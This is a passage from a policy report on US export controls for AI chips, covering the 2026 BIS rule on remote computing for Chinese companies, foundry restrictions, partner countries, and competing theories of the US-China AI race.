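|---|---|---|---|
| German carmaker | 1,000 | 15.8 million | No |
| Chinese online shop | 400 | 6.3 million | Yes, unless the recommender exemption applies |
| Chinese software company | 400 | 6.3 million | Yes |
| Singaporean start-up training a model for a Chinese bank | 200 | 3.2 million | Yes |

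The start-up counts because the rule covers computing "to or for" a restricted company. In the preamble, BIS gives the example of a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a D:5 company or provides models to one. The operator would have to know who its customer's customers are, and the start-up's invoice would not show a bank in China.

Together the last three customers have 15.8 million TPP, which is over the limit, though none is near it alone. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds that BIS did not clearly resolve whether to add separate customers together. The rule refers to access for "companies" in the plural, which favours adding them, and a careful operator would assume that they are added. If the online shop qualified for the exemption, the total would fall to 9.5 million, which is under the limit.

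If the operator replaced every H100 with a B300 and kept the same customers, the software company's 400 chips would total 21.6 million TPP, putting it over the limit by itself.

BIS also applies a second test, based on its reading of the older "for an entity" control. Holland & Knight explain that this control applies if a restricted company is the exclusive or primary remote user of a data centre, with more than 50% of its computing power. No customer in the Norwegian example comes close to that share. But if a small operator owned 500 H100s and rented 300 to one Chinese company, the control would apply, even though the rented chips total only 4.7 million TPP.

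The small operator might even be treated more harshly than the larger one. In its January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026), BIS tells officials to presume denial when chips are for a Chinese-owned company outside China. If officials applied that policy to the 300 chips, they would probably refuse the small operator, while the larger one would get case-by-case review.

### Who has to check whom

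An exporter shows it lacks "knowledge" by collecting evidence from the data centre. It must be able to tell BIS how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. BIS included indirect control to stop companies from avoiding the rule through spin-offs and restructurings. If the data centre will not or cannot answer, BIS presumes the exporter knows of a forbidden use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping.

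This makes the chip seller answerable for people it has never met, and sellers have reacted by asking for far more than the rule requires. Early in November, before BIS published the rule, Nvidia reportedly told foreign cloud companies that at least 51% of their revenue had to come from outside China. That figure resembles BIS's 50% test, but it measures revenue rather than computing power. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) includes the reaction "It will definitely hurt business". *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reports that after the rule came out, Nvidia warned customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to legal action.

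By 27 November, suppliers were telling smaller cloud companies that they could not buy Nvidia processors if Chinese firms rented any of their capacity, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Провайдеры, сдающие мощности Китаю, останутся без чипов Nvidia* (2026). The rule would let such a company rent several hundred H100s to Chinese customers. But a supplier that lets cloud companies have some Chinese customers has to keep checking how many there are, what they do and who owns them, and refusing them all takes less work. The control may therefore be much stricter in practice than the rule BIS wrote, at least where Nvidia's distributors have other buyers waiting.

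#### The 90-day transition

BIS did not exempt existing contracts. A data centre that was already providing "significant" computing power to restricted companies must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November 2026, or "face future export restrictions". Because the licence must be granted by then, an operator that applied on 1 December would need an answer within 78 days, and many technology exporters report waiting much longer than that.

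Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also note that BIS did not define "significant" in this clause or explain how the clause fits with the main requirement, which applies when someone exports or transfers a chip. An operator that changes nothing after 19 November does neither. BIS seems to have dealt with this by threatening the operator's future supply instead of declaring its existing service illegal. That threat is serious for a cloud company that has to replace its chips every few years. Chips that were already on their way when the rule took effect have a separate 30-day grace period.

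### The five countries

The requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil concerns physical diversion, so it applies even if a data centre has no Chinese customers. BIS considers these countries to have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". It cites no figures in the rule's summary, and a place on a list of large importers is a weak reason to suspect a country that also hosts many American data centres.

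Buyers with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt, but the exporter must report each month's shipments by the first business day of the next month. The report must include the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination and any further users, and the product, its classification, TPP, quantity and date (National Law Review, 2026). BIS will then know roughly where American companies' chips are in these countries, which it did not systematically know before. The exemption does not cover rented computing, so an American cloud company in Johor still needs a licence to give Chinese customers access to more than 12 million TPP.

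For everyone else, officials decide case by case. They consider the effect on US national security and foreign policy, how well the country's export controls work, and how well its government coordinates with BIS on enforcement. Singapore, a founding signatory of Pax Silica, now has a weaker starting position for an ordinary chip order than Jordan, where officials presume approval even though the country is on a list of missile concerns.

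### Chips made to a Chinese design

A Chinese company can also design its own AI chip and have a foreign foundry make it. CSIS reported in 2025, citing government officials, that TSMC had unknowingly made more than 2 million processor dies for Huawei's Ascend chips through intermediaries. The January 2025 foundry rule was a response to that kind of deception and requires foundries to presume that any logic chip of 16 nanometres or finer is controlled.

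In June 2026, two senators, one from each party, complained that foundries could still make advanced AI chips for Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries (Reuters, *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole*, 2026). The November rule largely does what they asked. It removes two of the ways to rebut the presumption if the designer, or its ultimate parent, is in a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country or one of the five newly controlled countries. For these designers, a packager's statement that a chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors no longer rebuts the presumption. The designer must generally be "approved", which BIS decides company by company, or "authorised", which depends largely on where the company is based. Otherwise, the foundry needs a licence to ship a chip of the controlled class to any country.

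TSMC acted the day after the rule took effect. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that the company would halt some Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and smaller unless the customers obtained US licences. Most Chinese designers would have to use older 28- and 40-nanometre processes, without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. They could still make many useful chips, but not competitive AI chips, and the restrictions may close one of China's last routes to advanced processors from abroad.

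The presumption also affects chips unrelated to data centres. Nikkei Asia reported that TSMC had also held shipments for non-Chinese designers while it reviewed their status, and that chips for phones and self-driving cars were among those at risk. TSMC has not confirmed this, as The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) points out, and nobody has said how many shipments it held or for how long. The presumption already existed, though Tom's Hardware presents it as new, but designers in places such as Bangkok or Tel Aviv can no longer rebut it simply by counting transistors.

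South Korean companies may lose business too. They had used approved packagers as a fast track for orders from chip designers in third countries, and *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다* (이, 2026) describes worries that closing it will hurt Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging firms. BIS's reason, according to the same report, is that Chinese companies could place orders through paper companies in those countries. The harm to Korean firms and the risk of diversion could both be real, because orders from a genuine start-up and a front company look much alike. BIS has chosen to require the start-up to prove it is genuine.

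### Malaysia, Singapore and Israel

The rule's timing was awkward for American diplomacy. The announcement by BIS (2026) is dated 15 November, the day Singapore and Israel signed the San Francisco Declaration, although the text became public on the 16th.

#### Malaysia

Article 5.2 allows the United States to take Malaysian cooperation into account, and BIS has now given officials a way to do so by publishing a review policy in which coordination on enforcement is one of the factors. If Malaysia can show that it has stopped suspicious shipments, officials have a stated reason to approve its companies' applications. A country that had signed no agreement could make the same argument, though, because the rule applies this factor to all five countries.

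Malaysia was already gathering evidence of this kind. The week before the rule, its trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Regulators could compare the two figures and question a company that has imported 10,000 chips but draws only enough electricity for 2,000. Together with the export permits Malaysia introduced in 2025, the disclosures could give BIS better information than its own few inspectors can collect, if Malaysia shares them.

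#### Singapore

Singapore's government first said that it was reviewing the rule (EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026)). A day later, on 18 November, it agreed with Washington to follow up on arrangements "to facilitate continued trusted access" to advanced American technologies (CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026)). The licence requirement began the next day.

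This is another streamlining clause, and it left the licence requirement in place. Its value depends on what the two sides arrange next. The word "continued" is better for Singapore than a promise of future access, because it implies that existing access should not get worse. The UAE's list of approved buyers is an obvious model, and BIS could write a similar list for Singapore without removing the general licence requirement.

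Singapore can also point to its own enforcement. In February 2025 its prosecutors charged three men with fraud, accusing them of misleading suppliers about the destination of servers that officials suspected contained Nvidia chips. But Megaspeed is also a Singapore company, and the allegations about it will make it harder to persuade Washington that the country is a safe place to send chips.

#### Israel

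Because Israel is in group D:4, its chip designers have lost the easier ways to rebut the presumption and cannot become authorised. An Israeli start-up with a modest 16-nanometre camera chip must seek individual approval from BIS or face licensing, while a Taiwanese competitor may qualify as authorised. But Israel is also in group A:6, so shipping Nvidia chips to Israeli data centres still doesn't require a licence on the basis of destination.

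On 30 November Nvidia said that its partners planned to use more than 200,000 Blackwell and Rubin GPUs in Israel by 2030 (The Wall Street Journal). This is a company's sales plan, not a concession from the US government, and it does not help Israel's chip designers. If Israel's government wants to help them, its most direct request would be to join the groups that qualify for authorised status, which would require BIS to change the EAR.

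### Is renting out a chip an export?

BIS's new position does not flatly contradict its old advice on cloud computing, because section 744.24 regulates the chip, not the service. The EAR cover the chip wherever it is, and BIS has long restricted goods by end use, such as use in weapons programmes. Renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies is now a restricted end use. The EAR also define an in-country transfer to include a change of end use, so on this reading an operator that begins such rentals has transferred the chip and needs a licence.

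Each step has some basis in existing law, and Bureau of Industry and Security officials call the control "a logical extension of existing controls". The last step is the weakest, because it treats an ordinary business decision as a transfer even though nothing changes hands.

Opponents can also point out that the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026 (Li, in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), which suggests that BIS lacked the authority over remote access that the House voted to grant. The vote is not conclusive, because legislators often pass laws to remove doubt, and a statute could also reach data centres inside the United States, which BIS's approach cannot.

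BIS's claim in the preamble that the 2023 control always covered data centres whose main remote user was a restricted company, and not only companies that received chips, is harder to defend. BIS invites anyone who broke this requirement to come forward. An article in the National Law Review describes the result as a retroactive prohibition that will surprise many companies in China and South-East Asia. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions "significant but contestable". An operator that rented most of its chips to one Chinese customer in 2024 could cite BIS's published advice and fairly argue that it had no warning. It must now either report itself for something it thought was legal or hope that BIS does not ask about it.

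The Export Control Reform Act limits judicial review of ordinary challenges to the rule, but a court might decide the matter if BIS tried to penalise such an operator. Until then, the operator's suppliers will probably settle the question in practice, since they can refuse to sell to it regardless of how a court would rule.

### What companies want changed

Most objections to the threshold are about measurement. Cloud customers do not usually rent a fixed set of chips. A customer might use 50 in the morning and 900 overnight, and several customers may share the same hardware. BIS has defined how to add up the TPP of a group of chips, but has not made clear how to decide which chips a customer has "access" to. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer sensibly advise companies to document whatever method they adopt, which suggests that two honest operators could reach different totals. Morrison Foerster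 recommend commenting publicly on the threshold and the method of adding up capacity.

Contracts are another difficulty. Many data centres signed long-term agreements that give them no right to ask who their customers' customers are, or to end the service if one of them is a company in Shenzhen. They would have to renegotiate before 17 February, and a customer who knows about the deadline has little reason to make concessions.

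The complaint that the rule is too broad is strongest for chip designers. A presumption that covers a ten-year-old manufacturing process will mostly affect ordinary chips, because those are most of what foundries make with it. An anonymous source told Nikkei Asia that delays would hit many start-ups in Asia. BIS could reduce the harm by approving designers quickly, but it has been losing the licensing staff it needs to do that. The complaint about customer checks is weaker. Banks already have to know who owns their clients, and a data centre that rents out a thousand highly sought-after chips can reasonably do the same.

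BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. That leaves 29 days before existing data centres must have their licences.

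## What easing controls for partners does to US-China competition over AI

Chinese companies rent American chips in countries friendly to Washington, and a streamlining agreement lets more chips go to such countries. This could help or harm the United States in its competition with China, depending on what keeps the United States ahead, which people in Washington disagree about.

### Denial and diffusion

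The denial theory holds that the American lead depends on keeping computing power from China. Feith (2026) argues for this theory in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*. Feith, a former National Security Council official now at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, grants that China has excellent engineers, plentiful energy and a government willing to spend. But he expects computing power to decide the contest, because a developer with more of it can train larger models, run more experiments and serve more users. He notes that executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly complained of having too few advanced chips.

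The diffusion theory holds that the lead in AI depends on how much of the world builds on American chips and models. Helberg, the State Department official who launched Pax Silica, told Kyiv Post that winning takes "the best innovation and the most diffusion". A company that builds its systems around Nvidia's chips tends to write software for them and buy the next generation, and its purchases help fund American research. TechNet, an association of technology executives, argued similarly against the AI Diffusion Rule, warning that overly broad controls would cede digital infrastructure markets to competitors, including Chinese ones.

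Under the denial theory, the danger in selling 1,000 H100s to the imaginary Jordanian company is that a Chinese firm will end up using them. A streamlining agreement is therefore worth signing if Jordan supplies better information about the company's customers, but a shorter wait has little value in itself. Under the diffusion theory, the danger is that the company may give up after waiting a year and order from Huawei, so an agreement could succeed without changing any rule if it got the company an earlier answer. Careless easing should lead to more computing power in Chinese hands if the denial theory is right, and slow licensing should lead to Huawei servers in Amman if the diffusion theory is right.

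The two camps disagree more about China than about partners. Feith supports the AI Overwatch Act, a bill that would limit chip exports to adversaries and speed up exports to trusted allies. Helberg was defending the sale of H200s to China when he made his remark, and he acknowledged that spreading American technology creates more competition. The hardest cases are countries that want to do business with both powers. Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends sorting countries into tiers, as the Biden administration did, but treating partners such as India, Israel and Poland better. It also recommends using chips as leverage to make deals with "geopolitical swing states".

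### Who has the computing power

Researchers often count AI computing power in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* warns that this ignores memory, as TPP does. China's roughly 1.5 million H20s, for example, count as only 224,000 H100s.

By the end of 2025, the leading chip designers had sold AI chips worldwide with the combined computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. US allies have much less. Carnegie Endowment researchers found that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appeared to have less computing power than one cluster Amazon built for Anthropic.

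Other estimates of China's share run from 5% to 14%, mostly because they count different things. ChinaTalk added up every source it could find in April 2026:

| Where China's computing power comes from | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 |
| Huawei chips | 700,000 |
| Chips from other Chinese designers | 200,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 450,000 |
| Chips rented in other countries | 1,030,000 |
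| Total | 2.8 million |

The first two rows come to nearly 6% of the world total. That roughly matches Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which puts Chinese companies at just over 5%, excluding smuggled and rented chips. The other rows raise the share to 14% but are the least certain, since ChinaTalk's range for rented chips alone is 600,000 to 1.8 million. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on what Chinese models need, also came to about 2.8 million.

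The total has grown since then. ServerNews reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates it at 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and expects 8.8 million in 2027, with about 65% of that from American-designed chips. Chinese officials and scientists sometimes cite much higher shares. *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026) quotes an academician who puts China at 21% and the United States at 46%, but his figures are for computing capacity in general, which is a poor guide to advanced AI chips.

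### The partners' quotas in one unit

The table uses TPP to convert the licences described earlier into H100 equivalents, so they can be compared with these totals. A B300 equals about 3.5 H100s and a B200 about 2.3, though ChinaTalk, using 8-bit speed, counts a B200 as 2.5. The US total is 72% of 20 million, or 14.4 million, and the Chinese total is ChinaTalk's 2.8 million. Both are for roughly the start of 2026.

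| Permission | H100-equivalents | Compared with the US total | Compared with China's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 (UAE), November 2025 | 120,000 | 0.8% | 4% |
| Humain (Saudi Arabia), November 2025 | 120,000 | 0.8% | 4% |
| Firebird (Armenia), two licences | 165,000 | 1.1% | 6% |
| Qatar, through 2028 | 300,000 to 1.05 million | 2% to 7% | 11% to 38% |
| All four partners | 0.7 to 1.5 million | 5% to 10% | 25% to 52% |
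| BIS approvals for China, December 2025 to May 2026 | about 880,000 | 6% | 31% |

The Armenian row assumes that the first licence was for B200s, like those at the first site, and the Chinese row assumes that all the approved chips were H200s. Qatar's range is wide because Commerce did not name a chip. The Gulf's installed total is harder to estimate because most of its large data centres are still under construction.

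These quotas hardly affect the American lead. Feith cites an Institute for Progress estimate that the United States will produce 6.89 million B300-equivalents in 2026, or about 24 million H100-equivalents. Together, the four partners' quotas equal 3% to 6% of that output. The quotas are also shrinking relative to total sales, because the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

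The full Abu Dhabi campus would have about 5.7 million H100-equivalents if it held the 2.5 million B200s that Heim thought its 5 gigawatts could support. That is more than the Institute for Progress attributes to all of China in 2026. BIS no longer caps the approved buyers there, and at that size even a small share rented to Chinese customers would matter.

In six months, BIS approved about twice as much computing power for China as it had licensed for G42, Humain and Firebird together (last row). Anyone who wants to keep computing power from China therefore has more reason to look at the direct sales than at those three companies.

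### What China makes for itself

TrendForce estimates that Chinese suppliers, led by Huawei and Cambricon, will take nearly 80% of China's AI server market in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). It expects foreign suppliers' share to fall from 34% in 2025 to 21% in 2026.

Supporters of diffusion can cite that share as proof that controls hand the market to Huawei, but it is a large share of a market with too few chips. The Institute for Progress estimate that Feith cites gives Huawei only 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, or roughly 220,000 to 560,000 H100-equivalents. Even the top of that range is well below what BIS approved for China in six months. Epoch AI's estimate is slightly higher but similar in scale, at less than 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get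 foreign memory.

High-bandwidth memory is the main bottleneck. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that Chinese firms already make HBM2 and have announced plans to ship HBM3 in 2026, so the shortage may ease. According to ServerNews, Huawei says its Ascend 960DT training chip will be available in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned.

Epoch AI estimates that one of Huawei's largest data centres, in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. Such comparisons use the manufacturers' rated speeds, and ChinaTalk notes that outsiders have not been able to test properly how well large groups of Huawei chips work together.

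China is therefore becoming self-reliant faster than it is catching up. Domestic suppliers can win nearly all of the Chinese market while Chinese companies still lack the chips they want.

### The gap between the models

The gap between the best American and Chinese AI models is smaller than the gap in chips. The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese models are about 6.5 months behind, although the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power for training. As *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) summarises the institute's explanation, a 16-fold advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, but Chinese developers close about half of that gap through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. China has rejected American accusations that its developers do this maliciously.

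The size of the American lead also depends on the test. Heffernan cites Stanford's AI Index, which put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026, in a ranking based on which answers people prefer. Small differences in what users prefer can hide large ones on difficult tasks. A joint American and British assessment found that Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model released in July, performed significantly worse than the newest American models in cybersecurity. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, finds that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind, usually by months.

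Both theories have to explain a lead of this size. If 16 times the computing power produces a lead of only half a year, denial alone is a weak tool, and stopping distillation might protect the lead as much as stopping chips. Supporters of denial can answer that without the controls, China would have far more than a sixteenth of the computing power and would be even closer.

### Selling to China directly

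In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked exports of the H20, the chip Nvidia had designed for China. It lifted the block in July, and a month later it agreed to take 15% of the proceeds. In December it promised to allow exports of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's total processing performance (TPP).

The January 2026 rule that carried out this promise caps shipments of a chip to China and Macau at 50% of the quantity the exporter has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. BIS may count either units or total performance, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). The Institute for Progress estimated in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) that the rule could permit up to a million chips. Chinese buyers must also check their own customers, including anyone who uses the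 chips remotely, and exporters must name any remote users they expect in countries of concern.

The day before the rule took effect, the White House announced a 25% tariff on imported chips in the same performance range. Chips for American data centres, research and start-ups are exempt. BIS requires a laboratory in the United States to test every shipment bound for China, so H200s made in Taiwan must enter the country first, and the importer owes the tariff. Morgan Lewis links the tariff to Trump's earlier announcement that the government would take 25% of the revenue. The arrangement also seems designed to avoid the fee ban that complicated the H20 deal, because Congress lets the president impose tariffs on national security grounds.

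#### What Washington approved

In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing records for December 2025 to May 2026. They show approvals for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

US officials cleared 272,000 AI chips for four of China's largest companies. Tencent got permission for 150,000 and Alibaba for 75,000, and Baidu and the carmaker BYD shared the rest. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that Alibaba had asked for about 950,000, so officials refused most of the largest request. The Pentagon added Tencent to its list of companies linked to China's military in January 2025, long before Tencent got its licence, and added the other three in June 2026, after they got theirs.

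The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say that Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed his staff to approve these exports faster. Senator Warren had cited reports that he was holding up applications in general. If both accounts are right, Chinese buyers of H200s got something close to the priority that partner governments have been asking for. Nvidia's spokesperson described a slower process, telling Eastland and Ford in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that review and licensing took more than half a year and came with strict conditions.

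#### What China bought

Beijing then refused most of the chips. Feith told the Senate that China had received no H200s by April. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported in July that more buyers had licences but deliveries were still negligible. Chinese officials eventually let a few companies buy limited quantities. Nvidia took a $400 million charge for unsold H200s in the first half of the year.

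Nvidia finally reported $2.4 billion of sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2% of its data-centre revenue. The figure covers all its licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200. At roughly $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of what BIS had approved. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) relays a Reuters report that another 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter the mainland. Those would be worth around $18 billion, so Nvidia cannot have booked most of them as sales.

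On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments but did not explain why. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for them, had lost his job as chief executive the week before. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* reports that Trump has since pressured the board into reinstating him, so the halt may not last.

### The truce, rare earths and the summits

The H200 decision was part of a wider easing of tensions between the two governments. In October 2025, Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and paused a series of retaliatory tariffs and export controls. They have since agreed to extend the pause to January 2027.

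China's main leverage is its control of rare earths and the equipment for processing them. Feith describes how China used it against BIS's Affiliates Rule, which would have automatically extended Entity List restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned by a listed one. The administration shelved the rule after Beijing threatened retaliation, so a listed Chinese firm can still buy through a subsidiary that BIS has not listed.

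Malaysia's buyers faced a licence requirement despite its trade agreement. China has no agreement promising it easier treatment, but it got BIS to drop a rule by threatening to withhold something American factories need. Most of the partners in this report have nothing comparable to withhold. The Netherlands, South Korea and Japan come closest, because of their chipmaking equipment and memory.

Xi made a state visit to Washington in September 2026. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the American side had taken all export controls that are national security issues "off the table". China's list of eight results from the summit did not mention the controls. The two governments agreed to start a dialogue on AI risks and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. In May 2024, by contrast, Chinese officials tied progress on AI safety to the removal of chip controls, according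 to former Biden administration officials.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution attributes the change mainly to China's growing confidence in its own chip industry. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, adds that neither government could admit to a concession without trouble at home. The silence may help partner countries by making Washington less likely to trade away controls it has just asked them to copy. This protection is only partial, since Trump approved the H200 after talking to Xi, outside any formal negotiation over export controls.

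The rule on rented computing and foundries soon broke the calm, taking effect on the day Trump was due to meet Xi again in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures but did not specify them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). The MATCH Act could cause a larger dispute. Triolo says Chinese officials would see any new controls as a violation of the Busan agreement and retaliate strongly, probably with wider controls on rare earths. Those would also hurt Japanese, Korean and European manufacturers, so allies could be harmed by a law they had opposed.

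### Do partners choose American systems?

Supporters of easing controls say that access to American chips keeps partners from buying Huawei's. The Gulf deals are their best evidence. G42 sold its stakes in Huawei-related business and then received American chips. But Saudi Arabia is buying from Nvidia and AMD while Huawei still runs a cloud service there, which suggests that a partner can accept American chips without giving up Chinese suppliers.

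The Gulf states also had few alternatives to American chips. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips risked breaking American export rules. A few days later a Malaysian deputy minister announced a plan to install Ascend servers, and her government withdrew the statement almost immediately. Malaysia may have preferred American chips or feared American penalties. Huawei could not have supplied many chips anyway, because it cannot meet demand in China.

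For the next two or three years, a partner that Washington denies a licence will mostly have to wait, buy older chips or rent from an American cloud company. This weakens the claim that slow licensing hands the market to Huawei, at least for large data centres. The commercial risk remains, because a ministry that has waited a year for a licence may be more willing to buy from Huawei once Huawei has chips to spare.

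Models are a different market, and China is already a strong competitor there. Chinese developers give many of their models away, and anyone can run them on American chips. Heffernan notes that Chinese models often rank at the top by text processed on OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models, because they are cheap and open. A data centre in Kuala Lumpur full of Nvidia processors may therefore mostly run Alibaba's models. American firms still earn much more. Epoch AI estimates that the AI revenue of China's six leading AI companies is about 10% of that of OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

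CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* argued that controls could make Chinese open models more appealing. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, US controls would also have covered the weights of an advanced model trained on controlled American hardware, unless the developer published them. Second-tier countries would have had a reason to build on open models, and Chinese companies publish many of the best. BIS has withdrawn the rule, but those countries got a similar reason when foreign customers lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for 18 days in June 2026.

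#### Partners that want both

Many partners see no need to choose between the United States and China. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions* calls the UAE a critical test case for dealing with countries that want to balance relations with both powers. South-East Asia is another test case. Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026) reports that Chinese cloud companies and data-centre operators are expanding across Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, and they bring construction, jobs and customers. Lee's *China's Plan to Win the AI Race in Southeast Asia* (2026) warns that the United States will lose its influence over the region's AI standards unless it does better than China at local partnerships and services suited to each country. Faster chip licences would help the United States with only part of that work.

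Beijing tells these governments that American groupings are closed and exclusive, as its foreign ministry did after the San Francisco Declaration. Helberg says Pax Silica is a cooperative effort to strengthen supply chains and does not penalise countries outside it. But BIS now expects data centres in member countries to vet and limit their Chinese customers, so a government that hoped to serve both markets may find Beijing's description more accurate.

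### How much reaches China through partners

The evidence is stronger for denying China access to advanced chips. ChinaTalk estimates that remote access accounts for about a fifth of China's AI computing power in November 2026 and a third of the computing power it can use to train the most advanced models. Rented chips matter more for training because they are newer and grouped in larger clusters. An analysis by Will DePue, a former OpenAI employee, found signs that four Chinese developers used Nvidia's Blackwell chips for six leading models. The developers could have obtained those chips only by renting or smuggling them.

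Most of the large rental sites are in South-East Asia. Before the November rule, Chinese customers got far more computing power on the open market there than they have through any streamlining clause. The Institute for Progress had expected the capacity they rent to grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. ChinaTalk thinks the rule could add about six months to the American lead if Commerce enforces it, though Chinese companies may find other suppliers, such as data centres in the United States.

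For now, the licensed deals would probably leak much less computing power to China than smuggling has supplied. If a tenth of the computing power promised to the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Armenia and Qatar went to Chinese users, they would gain 70,000 to 150,000 H100-equivalents, at most about 3% of China's present total. The median estimate for smuggling through 2025 in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) is 660,000, several times as much. A negotiated deal with a named buyer and regular reports therefore looks safer than an open market where no one has to apply. The UAE's exemption for approved buyers lies between the two, so its reporting rules matter more than its quota did.

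### Do controls speed up Chinese self-reliance?

Nvidia argued for years that keeping American chips out of China would only help Chinese competitors. When BIS stopped H20 sales in 2025, Chinese buyers had to turn to Huawei, which overtook Nvidia as the largest source of new AI computing power in China, measured by rated speed. Their orders paid for Huawei's next chips.

Feith replies that China came to dominate high-speed rail, solar panels, batteries and drones without comparable American controls pushing it to do so. He thinks Beijing would pursue self-reliance anyway, and that selling it chips and machines would help that effort. He also points out that China is furthest behind where the controls are tightest, as in EUV lithography.

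When Washington offered China the H200, Beijing capped purchases and held hundreds of thousands of the chips at the border to protect domestic suppliers. This supports Feith's view that Chinese self-reliance is not mainly a response to American refusals to sell. But the offer came after three years of controls had taught Chinese officials not to depend on American supply, so they might have behaved differently in 2022. Feith also offers other explanations for Beijing's response, including that some officials were holding out for Blackwell chips or already getting better chips by other routes.

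The outcome also weakens the case for selling chips to China as a way to spread American technology. Helberg's argument depends on Chinese companies continuing to build on American chips, which the Chinese government will not allow for long. That obstacle doesn't exist in Malaysia or the UAE, so spreading American technology is a better argument for streamlining agreements than for selling the H200 to China.

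Controls on chipmaking machines work more slowly than controls on chips, but their effects may last longer. China can replace an H200 with a larger number of Ascend chips, but it needs foreign machines and memory to make enough of them. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard High Fence* describes the opposing view that overly broad controls could speed up self-reliance without any clear gain in security. Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) presents a more moderate view, that hardware controls alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI.

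### Asking allies to refrain

Approving AI chip sales to China makes it harder for Washington to ask allies to restrict their own companies' business there. Washington wants the Dutch government to stop ASML from servicing scanners that Chinese factories already own, but a Dutch minister can ask why ASML should give up that business when BIS has approved 879,000 AI chips for Chinese companies. South Korea can likewise ask why SK hynix should leave its cleanroom in Dalian empty.

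American officials defend allowing chip sales to China while restricting chipmaking machines by arguing that a chip provides computing power for a few years, while a machine lets China make chips for decades. Feith, who opposes the H200 sales, also considers machines potentially more important. The distinction is sound, but it allows the sales that Nvidia wanted and forbids the ones that ASML wants. Allies that suspect a commercial motive will be slower to match American controls, whatever a memorandum says.

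The January rule also doesn't protect partners from delays. Exporters must certify only that American customers' orders won't be delayed, not those from Japan, India or the UAE. A chip that BIS approves for Tencent could therefore delay one for a partner with a signed promise of easier access, although most partners want newer chips than the H200.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, says American policy could turn to bargaining with China or to strictly enforcing the controls, but considers a middle path more likely. If Washington bargains, it may let China buy chips nearly as good as the ones partners negotiated for, which would make the checks partners accepted look like a bad deal. Strict enforcement would keep partners' access valuable but bring more inspections and more refused customers. On a middle path, partners could not tell from year to year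 which of these policies they had agreed to.

### Keeping the option to slow down

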